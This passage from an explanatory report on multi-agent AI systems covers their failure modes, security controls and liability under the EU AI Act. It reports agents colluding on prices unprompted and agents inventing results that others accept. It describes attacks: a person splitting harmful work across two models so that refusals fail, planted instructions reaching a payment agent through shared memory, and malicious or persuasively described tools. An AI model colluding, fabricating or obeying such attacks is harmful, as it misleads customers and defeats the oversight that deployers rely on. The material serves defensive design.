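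| Swarm | Agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other | Several agents investigate a batch of faulty kettles | In any direction, including back to where it began |

A sequence suits work with fixed steps and is easier to control than a swarm, because software can check its few handovers. A swarm suits open-ended work, such as following several lines of inquiry.

### How groups of agents fail

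Miscoordination occurs when agents working on the same task interpret it differently. If a customer writes "please sort out my kettle", one agent might issue a refund while another sends a replacement. In a conflict, the agents have different goals. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, but a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold, so the customer is promised a refund and then refused it.

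Agents can collude without anyone instructing them to. Pricing agents at rival companies could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, a behaviour researchers have studied in ordinary pricing algorithms. A company's own controls would probably miss it, since each price change can look sensible by itself.

Errors can also spread between agents and grow. In IMDA's example, one agent invents an inventory figure, which leads later agents to order far too much or too little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a worse case, in which a small fault makes agents keep replanning and handing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents then produce invented results, which others accept as true, and one of them selects a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the group.

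A simple model shows how quickly handovers can get out of hand. If each task leads to $r$ further tasks on average, one request produces an expected total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{for } r < 1$$

At $r = 0.5$ the expected total is two tasks, and at $r = 0.9$ it is ten. Once $r$ reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. A small change to an agent's instructions could push $r$ past that point, so the software should cap the number of tasks that any one request can generate.

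IMDA is also concerned about agent sprawl, the unmanaged growth in the number of agents. Older and newer agents may not communicate well, and staff may not know where an agent came from. Some agents can create sub-agents, so the number can grow without any employee adding one.

### Experiments on combined agents

Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used AI models to produce software with security flaws. They obtained vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they used Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together, compared with under 3% when they used either model alone. To combine the models, they gave the more capable one the difficult parts of the job, which looked harmless, and the weaker one the easy but harmful part.

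Nugteren presents this as a failure that arose solely from interaction. But a person deliberately divided the work, so the experiment is better evidence about misuse than about accidents. The models are also old, so the 43% may not apply to current ones. The experiment still shows that refusing harmful requests isn't enough if an attacker can give each agent a request that looks innocent.

Another experiment, which Telukunta and colleagues cite, involved no attacker. Groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents repeatedly played coordination games, in which players do better by making the same choice. The groups developed shared conventions, along with collective biases that no agent had individually, so testing a single agent for bias would have missed them. These games are much simpler than office work, so the result shows that such biases can arise but not how often they would in a company.

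When a group of agents fails, finding the cause is hard. Nugteren reports that in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, the best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact faulty step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the failure logs and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better, but these figures are another reason to name an owner in advance.

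### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a human for actions with high stakes. Like other overlapping checks, approval by several agents adds much less protection if the agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose three agents each judge whether a refund is valid, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 72.9% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.1%. About one in 730 unanimous answers is therefore wrong.

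Now suppose the agents share a model that always misreads one kind of receipt, which appears in 5% of cases. Their errors in the other cases are independent, and each agent is still right 90% of the time overall. When the agents all agree, they are now wrong about 5.8% of the time.

Adding more agents doesn't help. If ten such agents all agree, the chance that they are wrong rises to about 8%, because ten agents are more likely than three to include one that makes a stray error and breaks the agreement on ordinary cases, while they always agree on the misread receipts.

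Reid and colleagues call this kind of shared weakness monoculture collapse. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. To reduce conformity bias, the shop can collect each agent's verdict before showing it the other verdicts, but this won't fix a weakness in a shared model. Since models from different developers can share errors too, comparing the receipt with the payment company's record would be a better check than a fourth agent's verdict.

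### Controls on messages and delegation

Agents need to verify who is sending them instructions. The security agencies recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both sides prove their identity with cryptographic certificates before they exchange data. They also want each message to carry proof that nobody has altered it and that it is recent. Without proof that a message is recent, an attacker could copy a genuine instruction to pay £45 and send it again.

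With a registry of permitted agents, an agent can refuse messages from any sender that isn't listed. But this check only establishes who sent a message, so if an attacker controls a registered agent, its false messages will pass.

IMDA therefore recommends that agents communicate in structured formats rather than free text. A message with fields for an order number, an amount and a reason code has little room for a hidden instruction. Adding a free-text field for comments would restore much of the risk.

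The agencies advise deployers to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating tasks without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. For the kettle refund, the supervising agent might authorise the payment agent to refund up to £90 on one order within ten minutes, with no right to pass that authority on. The payment software would check every grant back to the customer's request. Each grant should be no broader than the one above it and expire no later. Cancelling a grant should also cancel any grants that depend on it.

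The agencies also suggest dividing the work among three roles: Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In the shop, the Reader would extract facts from the customer's message but have no payment tool. The Orchestrator would decide what to do next, and the Actuator would make the payment without seeing the original message. This extends the separation between the model that reads untrusted text and the one that acts. The protection disappears if all three agents can write to the same memory, because a planted instruction could reach the Actuator through it.

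### Stopping a failure from spreading

IMDA recommends limiting shared memory, and the security agencies recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate parts of the network. For example, Stability Solutions, a company that builds blockchain systems, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible, but its first agent for outsiders, Howard, has a separate memory containing only selected information. Employees also check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them.

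The separate memory is a sound limit, but the internal agents choose what goes into it, so a mistake by one of them could still expose a secret. Checking every message by hand would also be difficult for a busy service, and Stability expects to drop that check as the agent improves.

MSD, the pharmaceutical company, applies a similar limit to suppliers. By default, an agent built into a supplier's software can act only within that supplier's products. The supplier has presumably tested it there, but may not have tested what happens when it changes data in another company's system. As a result, employees or separately approved software must move work between different suppliers' products.

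For the shop, the most important shared limit is on money. The refund and goodwill agents should both use the same record of how much has already been refunded or credited on each order. If the total limit is the £90 price of the kettle, the software will refuse the £50 credit once the refund has gone through, whichever agent requests it.

### Testing the whole system

IMDA advises deployers to test agents together as well as individually, checking for competitive behaviour and for how an attacker's takeover of one agent affects the others. The security agencies add chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break parts of the system to see how the rest responds. For example, the shop could make its order agent return a wrong date and check whether any other agent or rule catches it.

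Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Stability's 26 internal agents form 325 possible pairs and 2,600 possible groups of three, before counting different orders of events. It makes more sense to start with the actions that could do the most harm and trace which agents can influence them. Reid and colleagues recommend beginning with simulations, then exposing the system to real consequences in stages.

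Suitable tools may also be scarce. Telukunta and colleagues examined 22 products for managing agents and found none that fully covered behaviour arising from groups of agents. They judged the products against their own framework, so another reviewer might score some of them higher.

### Dividing responsibility among companies

A single refund agent can involve five companies. IMDA includes model developers, platform providers, tool suppliers, application developers and deployers in the supply chain, though one company often fills several of these roles. The table shows how these companies might divide the work for the shop.

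| Company | What it supplies | What it is best placed to control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model | How well the model resists planted instructions |
| Platform provider | The service on which agents run | Agent identities, logs, separation between customers |
| Application developer | The finished refund agent | Instructions, workflow, testing of the product |
| Tool supplier | The connection to the payment service | Security of the tool and accuracy of its description |
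| Deployer (the shop) | The task, the policy and the data | Permissions, the £100 limit, human approval |

It makes sense to assign responsibility to the parties that have control. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control. A model developer usually has more expertise but can't foresee every combination of tools and tasks. The deployer knows the task but often can't see inside the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a customer as a system's owner doesn't by itself make that customer responsible for parts it can't control.

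The shop is still responsible to the customer, whichever company caused the error, and usually has to rely on its contracts to recover the loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of fault. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so it would be little help to a shop whose only loss was an incorrect refund.

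### What to ask of a supplier's agent

IMDA advises deployers to cover security, performance and data protection in the contract. If a supplier's agent is opaque, they should ask what it can do and how it handles data, and look for technical features such as narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. The shop could add terms that require the supplier to give notice of changes and allow the shop to run its own tests. Each of these terms is more useful if the shop can check from outside that the supplier is meeting it.

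| What the shop can't see | What it can ask for | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the agent uses | Logs of every tool call and access | Compare the logs with the payment company's records |
| What happens to customers' data | Limits on storage and reuse | Create a fictional customer with a unique email address and see whether anyone else writes to it |
| When the supplier changes the agent | Notice before each change | Run the same test cases every week |
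| How well the agent resists attacks | Test results and permission to attack a test account | Send messages with hidden instructions |

These checks can reveal that a supplier has broken a promise, but they can't prove that it is keeping all its promises. A small shop may also have no power to negotiate with a large supplier. In that case, IMDA advises choosing another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less to do. For instance, the shop could let the supplier's agent draft refunds but keep the payment tool in its own software.

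A contract mainly helps after something goes wrong. If an agent leaks 10,000 customers' addresses, compensation from the supplier won't make those addresses private again. The supplier's promise to pay for losses is therefore a poor reason to give an agent access it doesn't need.

### Component lists and third-party tools

The shop's supplier probably uses software from other suppliers. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the shop can check the list to see whether its agent uses that component. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer buyers of agents to the US cyber security agency's guidance on these lists.

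An SBOM doesn't show that the components are safe, and it can go out of date because some tools and agents load new packages while they run. The agencies therefore also recommend confirming where each component came from, keeping a registry of trusted components, and restricting agents to approved versions of approved tools.

Approving a tool by name isn't enough, because attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine one's, a trick known as squatting. Agents also choose tools partly by their descriptions, and they choose persuasively described tools more often. A supplier that describes its tool as "the best and safest way to make any payment" could attract calls that should go to other tools. The agencies recommend plain descriptions in a standard format.

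A tool that runs on a supplier's server is harder to pin to one version because the supplier can change it without sending the shop anything new. The shop can store a fingerprint of the tool's approved description and block the tool if the description changes. This won't detect code changes that leave the description the same, so the shop still needs to limit what the tool can access and check what it returns.

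### Does the EU AI Act cover a chain of agents?

The EU AI Act covers individual agents, but there is a dispute about who is responsible when several companies' agents act together. Suppose a customer's personal assistant applies for a loan through a broker's agent. The broker's agent asks a data company's agent for the customer's income, receives a monthly figure, and labels it as annual. The lender's agent then refuses the loan.

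Nugteren argues that the EU AI Act isn't ready for such chains. It divides duties among model providers, providers of high-risk systems and deployers, on the assumption that each can assess the risks within its own control. In these chains, no company can see the whole exchange. Reports of serious incidents would also be split, because providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each provider would describe only what appeared in its own logs.

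The Act's text answers part of this argument. A company can become a provider by putting a system into service under its own name, even for its own use. If the lender bought all these agents and connected them to assess loans, it would probably be the provider of the combined system. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with other systems, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse such interactions, where relevant, after release. The provider of the lender's system must therefore consider that income figures from outside may be wrong.

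The 2026 amendments also help a company that turns someone else's product into a high-risk system. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. But these duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Many providers will have good reason to do so, which could leave the company adapting the system with full responsibility and little information.

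Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, several AI systems that form part of a larger one count as a single system. According to Enzai, an AI governance company, the draft extends this to agents with linked actions that "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". A company therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a loan decision among five agents that each do a minor task.

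Nugteren welcomes the Commission's draft guidelines but considers them limited to combinations that serve a single high-risk purpose. In *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6*, Gowling WLG takes the opposing view, concluding that companies must assess systems of several agents from end to end and that responsibility covers the full system. This is persuasive when one company has assembled the chain. It is less so for the loan application, because treating several agents as one system doesn't establish which of the four independent companies must test it.

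| Situation | Who answers under the high-risk rules | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A lender connects several suppliers' agents to assess loans | Probably the lender, as provider of the whole system | Information from suppliers that ruled out high-risk use |
| Independent companies' agents exchange data, and the lender's agent decides | The provider and deployer of the lender's system | A company with a clear duty to test the whole chain |
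| Agents with no high-risk purpose interact and cause harm | Nobody | Any high-risk duty, though other laws may apply |

The gap is therefore real, but narrower than the claim that nobody is responsible for chained agents would suggest. It is widest in the last case, such as when shops' pricing agents settle on higher prices. Nugteren acknowledges that competition law fits that situation better than the AI Act.

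Disclosure rules help a little when agents work in a chain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, agents that may interact with people must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, including when several agents work together. The loan applicant could then learn that the broker's agent acts for the broker, but might not learn that a data company's agent supplied the wrong figure.

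Nugteren proposes that providers state when they haven't tested a system with other agents, that agents carry identifiers investigators can verify, and that the AI Office coordinate investigations involving several companies. Testing every possible combination would be impossible, and these measures wouldn't require it. In the loan case, they would let an investigator ask the data company, the broker and the lender for records of the same exchange and find where a monthly income was treated as annual.
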